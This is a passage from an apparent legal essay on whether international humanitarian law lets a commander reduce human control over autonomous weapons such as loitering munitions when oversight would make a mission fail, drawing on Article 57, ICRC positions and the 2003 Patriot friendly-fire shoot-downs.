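# May a commander reduce human control over an attack when oversight would make the mission fail?

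## The question and the law it turns on

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and strike targets without further human intervention. Sea mines, the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, and some loitering munitions work this way. Loitering munitions are armed drones that circle an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, applies to all autonomous weapons. Armed forces, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much human control IHL requires a commander to keep. Part of the disagreement is about whether an attacking commander who could keep a person in charge of the weapon must do so even if it would make the mission fail.

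Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition against a missile launcher at the edge of a town. A radio link lets the operator see through the drone's camera and call off the attack, but the defenders pick up the link's transmissions and drive the launcher away before the drone arrives. With the link switched off, the drone arrives unnoticed, recognises the launcher by its shape and hits it, but nobody can stop the strike if a bus has pulled up alongside.

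In this example, oversight is possible, but keeping it defeats the mission. Two related situations are easier. In the first, oversight is impossible because hills or jamming block every signal to the weapon. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, written while he was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats it as close to a truism that the law cannot demand the objectively impossible. But impossibility excuses only the missing oversight, and the commander must still decide whether an attack without it is lawful. In the second, oversight is possible and has no military drawback, because the link works, the enemy cannot exploit it, and the operator has time to look. A commander who switches it off anyway has no good argument for exposing civilians to the extra risk. The dispute is about oversight that is possible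 but hinders the mission by slowing the attack, exposing the attacker or, as with the launcher, letting the target escape.

### Degrees of human control

The definition above follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the ICRC, whose mandate includes promoting that law. According to the ICRC, once activated, the weapon strikes whatever matches a generalised target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. The definition excludes a drone that only steers itself or stays locked on a target a person picked.

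Between full human direction and a machine acting alone lie several arrangements. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sorts them into five levels, which he adapted from research on how people supervise machinery:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the weapon strikes.
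4. A program selects a target, and the weapon strikes unless a person stops it.
5. A program selects the target and the weapon strikes with no human involvement.

Military writers often shorten this list to two phrases. A person is "in the loop" when they must approve each strike (levels 1 to 3) and "on the loop" when the weapon strikes unless they stop it (level 4). Reducing human control means moving down the list. When the operator cuts the drone's link, control drops to level 5.

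Level 4 covers a wide range of human control. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP), includes a version in which the person has only a restricted time to veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe a human supervisor who keeps the power to override the program and abort the attack. A supervisor has a good deal of control with two minutes and a clear picture of the situation but very little with two seconds, so the level alone does not determine how much protection civilians get.

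Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group, considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the operator has time to deliberate. He rejects the rest. He objects to level 3, where a person approves every strike, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Against level 4, he cites the Iraq war, in which an American Patriot battery shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew. These are reasons to distrust quick approvals, though an experiment with one interface cannot show that every approval step is worthless. They also mean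 that if approval has become a reflex, a commander who gives it up loses less human control than the names of the modes suggest.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use much the same scale but propose conditional rules instead of a single minimum. The level of control that the law requires would depend on features of the mission (where the weapon will operate, how it will perform its task). The launcher at the edge of a town could therefore require a different level of control from a launcher in an empty desert.

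The scale leaves out other forms of control. A commander can limit where a weapon operates, how long it stays active and what kinds of object it may strike, and these limits still apply if the radio link is lost. The drone cannot be recalled with its link off, but someone still decided where it would search and what it would search for.

### Existing rules and the missing one

No treaty sets a general rule on which of the five levels commanders must use. The ICRC wrote that, as of October 2025, IHL did not explicitly refer to autonomous weapon systems, apart from anti-personnel landmines. States agreed in 2019 that the existing law applies to such weapons, and a group of government experts has affirmed that human judgement is essential to using them lawfully. That does not settle when the judgement must be made. A commander exercises judgement by approving each strike, but also by studying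 the area carefully and then launching a weapon that nobody can recall. Some lawyers go further and read the existing rules as requiring no human judgement in selecting targets.

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. Whoever switches the weapon on must be satisfied that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Lowering control therefore moves the legal judgement earlier and makes it harder. A commander who has cut the link has to judge beforehand everything the drone might mistake for a launcher during the next hour, rather than leaving an operator with a live picture to judge one launcher at one moment.

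The dispute therefore depends on rules that states wrote for all weapons. The most basic is distinction, which requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. They also may not attack medical and religious personnel, or fighters who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight because of surrender, capture, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Below, "protected persons" refers to all of these people. An object such as a building or a truck is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A launcher meets that test by its nature, but a requisitioned delivery van meets it only while soldiers are using it. This is why the ICRC considers pre-set target profiles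 so risky for anything other than plainly military equipment.

Indiscriminate attacks, which strike military objectives and civilians without distinction, are also unlawful. So are disproportionate attacks, in which the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. All these rules apply to "attacks", a term that covers acts of violence in both offence and defence, so a commander who goes out to strike is bound by the same rules as one who is stopping an incoming raid.

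### Article 57, duty by duty

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. A few qualifying words determine how much room each step leaves for military convenience. The ICRC matches each step to a rule of customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty.

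| Duty on the attacker | Qualifying words in Article 57 | Customary rule, by the ICRC's numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | None | 15 |
| Verify that the target is a military objective | "everything feasible" | 16 |
| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | "all feasible precautions" | 17 |
| Refrain from launching a disproportionate attack | None | 14 for the ban; 18 for the duty to assess, with "everything feasible" |
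| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | None | 19, with "everything feasible" |
| Give effective advance warning | "unless circumstances do not permit" | 20, with the same exception |
| Pick the target whose attack endangers civilians least | Only where a choice exists between targets of similar military value | 21 |

The duty of constant care applies most widely, covering troop movements and manoeuvres as well as attacks. Quéguiner argues that this breadth gives it legal force of its own, although many readers take it for a preamble. Quéguiner also concedes that the duty is relatively abstract. It would be hard to derive a particular level of human control from it.

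The duty to verify targets bears on control more directly. In Quéguiner's account, attackers must use the most effective means reasonably available, look for more information when in doubt, and hold fire on mere suspicion, but they do not have to be right about the target. He finds it hard to reconcile this with American strikes in Iraq in 2003, when US forces reportedly attacked buildings on evidence that a high-ranking leader was inside, without firm knowledge of which one. He accepts a faster procedure for targets that appear suddenly, but insists that it still leave room for practical precautions. In *Feasible precautions during urban attacks*, Griffiths, a British Army major writing in a personal capacity, similarly argues that an attacker in a city who cannot fly a surveillance drone over the target, because of smoke or because the army owns none, must still consider alternatives such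 as sending soldiers to look. The camera in a loitering munition is also a means of verification, and the last one before impact. An attacker who cuts its link gives up a check that the duty covers for as long as the check is feasible.

A rule on control fits most naturally under the duty governing the choice of means and methods, because how a weapon operates is part of how the attacker uses it. Quéguiner argues that this duty covers more than the accuracy of bombs in crowded places. It can also affect the timing, angle and place of an attack. In 2003, American forces tried to bomb Iraqi cities at night, when people had left the streets. In 1991, commanders advised pilots to fly along the length of urban bridges so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and miss the houses. In the same war, the coalition decided against an amphibious assault on Kuwait City partly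 because street fighting would have caused great harm to civilians.

The law is less settled on whether the duty can dictate a choice of weapon. Quéguiner quotes the legal scholar Danielle Infeld, who held that nothing in the law of war regulates which type of weapon an attacker must use against a given target, and he reports that most legal writers lean toward her view. He himself argues that states need not buy the most precise weapons on the market but must use such weapons if they have them and can practically do so. By that reasoning, a force whose drones have a working veto must use it where practically possible, but a poorer force does not break the rule merely by lacking one. The ICRC goes further and holds that an attacker may have to choose a different weapon if that weapon would allow a person to intervene.

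The duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends furthest down the ranks. It applies when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack would be disproportionate. Quéguiner gives the example of a tank driver under orders to destroy a bridge, who sees a crowd of fleeing civilians take shelter beneath it. The driver may not assume that the planners allowed for the crowd, and must at least suspend the attack to let the people leave or to ask for confirmation of the order. When a drone has no link to an operator, nobody is in the driver's position. Whether a commander may arrange an attack so that nothing can become apparent to anyone is a separate question. The Protocol states the duty to stop without qualification, but the ICRC's version of the customary rule requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to stop, so states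 that have not joined the treaty can argue about what was feasible.

Attackers need not give a warning when circumstances do not permit one. Quéguiner explains that this covers cases where a warning would destroy or seriously compromise the operation's chances of success, usually because the attack depends on surprise. The last duty is to choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one that endangers civilians least. If cutting telephone lines far from any town would achieve much the same as bombing the telephone exchange in the town centre, the attacker must cut the lines. On the same principle, a commander who could gain a similar advantage by attacking a launcher in open country, with less danger to civilians, would have to leave alone the one at the edge of town.

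Article 57 assigns three of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack": verifying targets, choosing means and methods, and refraining from disproportionate attacks. It does not say who bears the other four. In 1977 the Swiss and Austrian delegates wanted to limit the article's obligations to high command because they feared that junior soldiers would be required to make judgements beyond their ability. That reading is too narrow for the duty to cancel an attack, since the soldiers carrying it out are often the ones who learn that something has changed. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC places the obligations on commanders and other users, not on the machine.

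The Protocol governs international armed conflicts, and the United Nations counted 174 states bound by it in October 2020. Israel and the United States are not among them, so its rules bind those two only where they are also customary law. The ICRC claims customary status for the whole list, while Griffiths says only that several of the rules have it. In a talk at the Sanremo roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, published by IIHL (2021), a speaker accepted that custom requires some precautions from every attacker but said their exact scope is disputed. The speaker stressed that these views were not those of the Israeli military. An American or Israeli commander can therefore contest the details of a precaution, but can hardly deny having a duty to take precautions.

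### What "feasible" means

When oversight would hinder a mission, the legal answer depends almost entirely on the word "feasible". The duties on verification and on means and methods require keeping the drone's link open if that is a feasible precaution, but not otherwise.

The Protocol does not define "feasible". The definition most states now accept comes from later treaties on particular weapons, starting with the 1980 protocols on mines and on incendiary weapons. It describes a feasible precaution as one that is "practicable or practically possible" given the whole situation at that moment, which covers humanitarian as well as military considerations. Belgium, Canada and the United Kingdom adopted the same definition for Protocol I in statements made when they ratified it. According to Griffiths, the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recognised it in the Galić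 case as the established position of states.

That formula grew out of an argument at the conference that drafted the Protocol. Delegates adopted what became Article 57 in May 1977, by 90 votes to none with 4 abstentions, and several then explained how they understood "feasible". The Turkish delegate took it to mean what was practicable in all the circumstances, including those "relevant to the success of military operations". West Germany and Canada recorded similar wording. The British delegate referred to all the circumstances at a given moment, "especially" those bearing on military success. The Dutch delegate gave almost the same definition but did not mention military success.

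The ICRC objected to the British version in its 1987 Commentary on the Protocol. According to Quéguiner, the objection was that a test that takes the success of military operations into account seemed to let belligerents put their military interests ahead of humanitarian imperatives. The United Kingdom had by then signed the Protocol but not ratified it. When it ratified, its declaration put humanitarian considerations alongside military ones. Canada's statement moved in the same direction between 1977 and ratification.

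Griffiths describes the drafting history as pointing all along to a balance between humanitarian considerations and those relevant to military success. That seems to overstate the humanitarian element in the 1977 statements. In their explanations, Turkey, West Germany, Canada and Britain mentioned military success but nothing specific about humanitarian considerations, which entered the formula later. But states wrote the later wording into treaties, so it deserves more weight than oral and written explanations that a handful of delegations gave after a vote.

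The two versions can give different answers about the launcher. In its strongest form, the broad reading treats any precaution that would make the mission fail as infeasible. Keeping the link open would let the launcher escape, so the commander has no duty to do so and may drop to level 5, provided that the attack breaks no other rule. This reading is attractive because a precaution that guarantees failure seems pointless to anyone planning an attack. Its weakness is that the attacker defines the mission. "Destroy the launcher" allows several methods, but "destroy the launcher tonight, from the air, without risking a pilot" allows very few, and each detail the commander adds makes another precaution infeasible. A commander could therefore avoid a duty meant to limit military choice by defining the mission narrowly enough.

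Even the 1977 statements do not quite support that version. They include circumstances relevant to the success of "military operations" among all the circumstances to be considered, but they do not treat success as decisive. The success of "military operations" also need not mean the success of every strike, since a campaign can go well even if one launcher escapes.

On the balanced reading, losing the mission weighs heavily, but the commander must compare that loss with the protection the open link would give civilians. If the launcher stands in an empty quarry and is about to fire on a crowded base, the link protects almost nobody and keeping it open would lose an important mission, so a commander could reasonably call it infeasible. If the launcher stands beside a market and an equally good chance to strike will come tomorrow, the protection for civilians outweighs the loss of the mission.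 Griffiths applies the same kind of reasoning to precision-guided munitions. A commander may want to save them for a later battle, but the law may require using them now if their humanitarian benefit outweighs the disadvantage of lacking them later.

The text supports opposing arguments. The exception for warnings suggests that the drafters knew how to release attackers from a precaution that would ruin an operation, and that they meant something narrower by "feasible". This is not conclusive, because the duty to warn is much older than the rest of Article 57 and earlier treaties had routinely softened it, so the different wording may be inherited. On the other side, the duty to take feasible precautions concerns the choice of means and methods for an attack. A commander can argue that it presupposes an attack with some prospect of working, and that only the rules on distinction and proportionality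 can forbid the attack itself. A supporter of the balanced reading would reply that humanitarian considerations count for little if they must give way whenever the attacker would otherwise lose the target. The accepted definition does not settle this disagreement, but it does rule out the extreme views that every technically possible precaution is always compulsory and that any precaution that would defeat the mission is automatically excused.

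### Rules that mission success does not relax

If keeping the link open is infeasible, the duties to verify and to choose careful methods no longer require it. The attack must still be proportionate and must not be indiscriminate, and neither requirement contains the word "feasible". Griffiths makes this point about explosive weapons in cities. Even when a commander has ruled out every other means of attack, the strike must not go ahead if the expected civilian harm is excessive or the attack would be indiscriminate.

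The proportionality rule already takes the mission's value into account, because it weighs the anticipated military advantage of destroying the launcher against the expected harm to the people near it. If the harm is excessive compared with that advantage, a commander who argues that the mission would otherwise fail is counting the same advantage twice. The advantage must also be "concrete and direct" and come from this attack, which excludes vague appeals to the importance of winning the war. Some states insist on judging the advantage from an attack as a whole, so that the advantage counted for a strike on one radar can include that of a larger raid against an air-defence system. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong together, provided the whole is a finite event with defined limits.

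Switching off the link also changes the expected harm that the commander must weigh. An operator with a link can wait for the bus to leave, but without one the commander must allow beforehand for the bus and for anyone else who might foreseeably be near a launcher during the search. An attack on the same target can therefore be proportionate at level 4 and disproportionate at level 5, even if the target's military value is unchanged.

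The ban on indiscriminate attacks applies regardless of military advantage. It covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks using a method or means of combat that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon set to attack enemy troop carriers is indiscriminate in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, however valuable the troop carriers are. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate for a commander to activate the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it, and compares this to firing blind. If the drone cannot reliably distinguish a launcher from a crane lorry and crane lorries are working nearby, the operator's veto may be the only thing that makes the attack lawful.

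The dispute is therefore limited to attacks that would be lawful under both rules without an operator but would probably harm fewer protected persons with one. Suppose planners expect the drone to kill one passer-by with the link off and nobody with it on, and the launcher is important enough that one death would not be excessive. Proportionality permits the strike either way. Only the duty to take feasible precautions could oblige the commander to keep the link on and accept that the launcher will probably escape.

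## Ship defences and radar-hunting munitions: the same autonomy in defence and in attack

Commanders who defend ships, bases and towns against missiles and rockets routinely give up approving each shot, and few people object. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defences with a mode in which the weapon fires unless a person stops it. Far fewer weapons use similar autonomy to attack. The best known is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the ship defences Phalanx and Aegis, the Patriot missile system and Harpy-type munitions together as weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The list is a fair description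 of the machinery, but it does not settle whether the reasons for accepting that machinery in defence also apply to an attack.

### Seconds to stop a missile

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that serves as a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Aegis works at longer range and links a warship's radars and computers to its missiles. On land, Patriot batteries fire at aircraft and ballistic missiles, while Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets and shells.

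An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. In that time the ship's defences must detect the missile, track it, aim, and hit it far enough away that the wreckage does not reach the ship. Waiting for a person to study a screen and approve the shot would use up most of that time. Aegis usually has longer, but a missile skimming the waves stays below the ship's horizon until it is less than about 30 kilometres away, which leaves roughly a minute and a half.

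The people in charge therefore exercise most of their control beforehand. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting, one speaker describes C-RAM, a system that protects military bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft and works out the zones in which the system will fire. The commander decides when to activate it. It then detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rounds by itself, while the commander watches and can switch it off. Bullets that miss destroy themselves in the air.

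Participants at the meeting asked whether anyone would have time to use the off switch. The speaker replied that C-RAM operates only for limited periods, which reduces the danger but does not show that anyone could intervene in time. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators of such systems may be too late to prevent a first wrong shot. They can still stop the weapon from firing again, and because they work on the same ship, vehicle or base as the weapon, they can physically disconnect it if the software fails.

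Civilians are safe from that first shot mainly because they are seldom in its path. These defences fire at objects rather than people, and a falling mortar shell moves differently from any aircraft a civilian would be in. The gun covers a small area that its operators know. The speaker said C-RAM had caused no reported harm to bystanders in 11 years. Another speaker put Iron Dome's success rate at almost 90 per cent but said it had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. Where Iron Dome protects a town, failing to fire also endangers civilians, so waiting for a person's approval is not obviously safer.

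### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot crews have more time than Phalanx crews, so their mistakes are better evidence of what supervision can achieve. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with air defence systems, much of it as a US Army psychologist. He divides an engagement into four steps. First, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it. Second, the crew add what they know from other sources. The third step is the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator halts it. Fourth, the missile flies to its target, and the operator can still abort it in flight.

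Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.

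Late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March local time), a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

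Their main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. The inquiry concluded that its encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used might have identified it, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Its crew therefore lacked wider information about which aircraft were in the air.

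The inquiry traced much of the error to choices made long before the crew fired. Programmers had given the computer very broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, based on missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them. Trainers had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had followed the existing rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed, but found the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

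Commanders responded by adding a human step, requiring Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone had taken a second look and brought a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

Accounts of the second case differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and either did not know or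 forgot that units in automatic mode would then fire at once. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18. In both versions the extra step failed to prevent the mistake, though people decided to fire only in Central Command's.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy barrage, which never came. Its designers had a good argument that the mission required speed, but that argument was much weaker when nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control.

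After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from shooting without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get authorisation, and Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came. Commanders had restored human control, at the risk of making the defence fail, to protect their own pilots, whom IHL does not require them to spare. This case counts against a commander's claim that no army could accept such a risk to protect civilians.

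Ships can also fire on the wrong target when a human authorises each shot. In December 2024 the captain of the Gettysburg, an American cruiser with Aegis, fired on two F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea after the ship's crew had identified them as Houthi cruise missiles. Two aviators ejected before the first missile struck, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators held the captain responsible and found that the ship's IFF was not working properly and that the sailors on watch did not know it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), on the same investigation, reports a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In the worst case, in 1988, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the Vincennes, mistook an Iranian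 airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board.

The value of human approval depends on how much the person giving it can find out in time. An American general described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to believe that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He would keep the automatic mode, since a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once would be overwhelmed without it. But he wants commanders to use it only where the situation calls for it, with crews who expect the computer to be wrong sometimes.

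### Hunting a radar

The crew that shot down the Tornado mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which, like the Harpy, homes in on a radar's transmissions. A pilot normally fires an anti-radiation missile at a particular radar, and if the radar's operators switch it off in time, the missile may lose its target. A loitering munition like the Harpy can keep circling until the radar comes back on.

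An attack with a Harpy-type munition begins with choosing a search area and the radar signals that will count as a match. The crew launch the munition, which flies to the area and follows a search pattern. Its receiver picks up radar pulses, and its computer compares them with the stored signals. When the computer finds a match, the munition dives towards the source and explodes. Nobody monitors the search or approves the dive, and the crew do not know in advance which radar the munition will hit.

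Scharre and Horowitz found no other munition of this kind in operation in 2015. The United States had a loitering anti-ship missile in service in the 1980s but withdrew it in the 1990s, and it never deployed Tacit Rainbow, an experimental radar-hunting munition. Armed forces had been slow to adopt such weapons, but the ICRC listed "offensive" loitering munitions among current military trends in 2025.

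A human check before the dive can make the mission fail in two ways. An operator needs time to receive a picture, look at it and answer, and the radar's crew may have switched off and driven away by then. The check also requires a data link, which defenders can jam, as they routinely do to drones in Ukraine, or detect from its transmissions, as in the launcher example.

How much the delay matters depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to get bombers past an air-defence site, a radar crew that stops transmitting for fear of attack helps them almost as much as the radar's destruction would, so an operator who hesitates and loses the target may still achieve the mission. If the aim is to remove the radar for the rest of the war, letting it escape is a failure.

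The danger to civilians comes mostly from what is around the radar. Suppose the defenders have mounted an air-defence radar on the roof of a port building where dockers are unloading grain. The munition matches the signal correctly, and the radar is a lawful target, but the signal carries no information about the dockers below or about the crane controls in the same building, whose loss could hold up food for a city. The ICRC says attackers must count such indirect harm when it is reasonably foreseeable. By placing the radar there, the defenders may have broken their own duty to keep military objects away from civilians, but that does not release the attacker from its duties. An operator with a camera might notice the dockers. Without a camera feed, the commander has to know before launch every place in the search area where a matching radar might be transmitting, including places a mobile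 radar could reach in the meantime.

A radar signal can also mislead people about who is transmitting. In a third incident in 2003, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they believed to be an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. Because a person chose that target, the incident does not support automatic selection, but it does suggest that a person who knows little beyond the radar's signal adds little protection.

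### The duty to consider another weapon

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that the use of an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify a failure to take precautions that were feasible in the circumstances of the attack, including any that would have been feasible with another means or method. The commander's duty therefore applies when choosing the weapon, before its design limits the options. On this view, a commander who uses a munition like the Harpy cannot excuse the lack of oversight by arguing that the munition has no link to keep open and that the law does not demand the impossible.

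The ICRC gives two examples of when the rules on precautions "may require" an attacker to use a non-autonomous weapon or another way of attacking. In the first, the autonomous weapon selects and strikes so fast that nobody can intervene to prevent civilian harm. In the second, using it makes it impossible to give civilians an effective warning. The rules may require the alternative if it is feasible and would minimise the harm by allowing the intervention or the warning. By the same reasoning, an attacker choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to prefer one that a person can quickly deactivate.

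The ICRC also says that a commander cannot fulfil the duty through technical safeguards alone, such as a mechanism that shuts the weapon down after a set time. Careful instructions before launch are not enough either, because attackers must keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. They may learn something that obliges them to stop. The ICRC therefore wants designers to let users monitor and deactivate autonomous weapons. A weapon that does not allow this should destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that shuts it down once it no longer serves its military purpose.

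The argument is persuasive within limits. If it were rejected, users of the least controllable weapons would have the fewest duties, and an army could avoid a precaution by buying equipment that cannot perform it. But the ICRC's wording is "may require", and it applies only where using the other weapon is feasible. Feasibility depends partly on military considerations, so an attacker can reply that using the other weapon would mean losing the target or the aircrew.

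The reply about aircrew is strongest when the alternative is a piloted aircraft. Air-defence radars guide missiles at aircraft, so sending a crew within range of one may get them killed, and their safety is a legitimate military consideration. Civilians might also gain little from the switch, because a pilot firing an anti-radiation missile from far away may see no more of the port building than the Harpy does. In that case, the added risk to the crew gives the commander a good reason to keep the Harpy.

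The same reply fails when the alternative is a loitering munition with an operator. One speaker at the 2016 ICRC meeting described TARES, a design for attacking equipment, with a range of 200 kilometres and a flight time of four hours. A person selects the target and launches the attack from a distance, so no aircrew are in danger. The remaining risk is losing the radar, and its size depends on the place and the enemy. A commander who has watched the defenders jam every link for a week has evidence that this alternative will fail, but merely knowing that links can be jammed is not such evidence.

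Attackers can also keep the Harpy and change the method. They might send a reconnaissance drone first, limit the search area to open country, or shorten the flight. None of these steps puts a pilot at risk or requires a communications link during the final approach. Attackers would have to give up radars near civilians or attack them another way, but they could still strike the rest. The ICRC's argument covers methods as well as weapons, so citing only the drawbacks of piloted aircraft does not answer it.

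In some cases, every alternative will still make success less likely. What the ICRC's argument requires then depends on the older disagreement about feasibility. On the broad reading, a commander can accept the whole argument and still send the Harpy, while on the balanced reading the commander will sometimes have to choose a weapon that is more likely to fail. The ICRC does not say that the safer weapon must always be chosen, so its wording fits the balanced reading better but does not prove it.

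Procurement leaves another gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an armed force has fielded a system. A force that has bought only munitions without links cannot choose a linked one and, on Quéguiner's reading, need not buy any. It must still consider its other weapons and methods, but the ICRC's argument gives it no reason to improve its stock. The proposed requirements for weapon design matter partly for this reason.

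### What changes when the commander is attacking

IHL does not apply looser rules to defence than to attack, and it is hard to tell the two apart by looking at the equipment. Trophy, a system that shields armoured vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades, works the same way in an assault as in a retreat. A radar-hunting munition may be protecting bombers already in the air. When someone at the 2016 meeting asked for a clear distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, a speaker said only that it depended on the case.

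A shortage of time is a reason to reduce human control when the enemy imposes it. A ship's crew with ten seconds to respond did not choose that limit. A crew launching a Harpy may have had days to study the map, and only the period in which the radar transmits is short. But some attacks are just as urgent as defence, for example when a radar switches on and begins guiding missiles at aircraft overhead. Defenders also have quiet periods in which they can prepare. The Tornado's crew died partly because nobody had loaded the codes or narrowed the criteria beforehand, and having only a minute to decide does not excuse either failure.

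The freedom to choose when to fire probably matters more than speed. A ship's captain who holds fire against a real missile may lose the ship, whereas an attacker who decides not to launch usually still has the munition and can try again later. Cancelling is therefore realistic far more often in attack than in defence. The difference shrinks if the chance will not return or if the radar will be used to kill people in the meantime, but the commander then has to show that one of these is true, rather than just call the mission urgent.

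The targets of radar-hunting munitions are more predictable than one might expect. A military radar, like the missile launcher, is plainly military equipment, and its signal is often distinctive. Patriot had a harder task in 2003, when it had to pick out a few missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft. If a recognisable target were enough to justify reducing human control, the case for doing so would sometimes be stronger in attack than in defence.

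Accepting Phalanx is not sufficient reason to accept a radar-hunting munition, because the place where the munition will strike is much less predictable. Phalanx fires from a ship whose crew can see the surrounding water. A radar-hunting munition may spend hours over inhabited land, and it will dive wherever it finds a matching signal. That is why the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to situations in which no civilians are present. By this test, a munition searching for a warship's radar over an empty stretch of ocean is about as acceptable as Phalanx, while a Phalanx left in automatic mode in a busy harbour is much less acceptable than one used at sea.

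Even over empty ocean, operators cannot stop a radar-hunting munition after launch. A speaker at the 2016 meeting was asked what should happen if an unmanned vehicle carrying Trophy lost contact with its operators, and answered that nobody should use the system where communications are unreliable. An operator who let it keep running would be accountable for the result. A single Harpy destroys itself in its first strike, so there is no second shot to prevent. But if a commander launches ten with the same faulty signal in their memories, all ten can make the same mistake, and nobody can call back the other nine after seeing where the first one struck.

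## NATO in Kosovo and Afghanistan: what a precaution costs the mission

Commanders had to weigh precautions against their military disadvantages long before computers could select targets. In Kosovo, where NATO fought from the air, and in Afghanistan, where it fought mostly on the ground, the alliance tightened its precautions partway through the war after killing civilians. These changes allow a rough comparison between how much commanders feared the precautions would hinder the mission and how much they actually did.

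### The 15,000-foot rule

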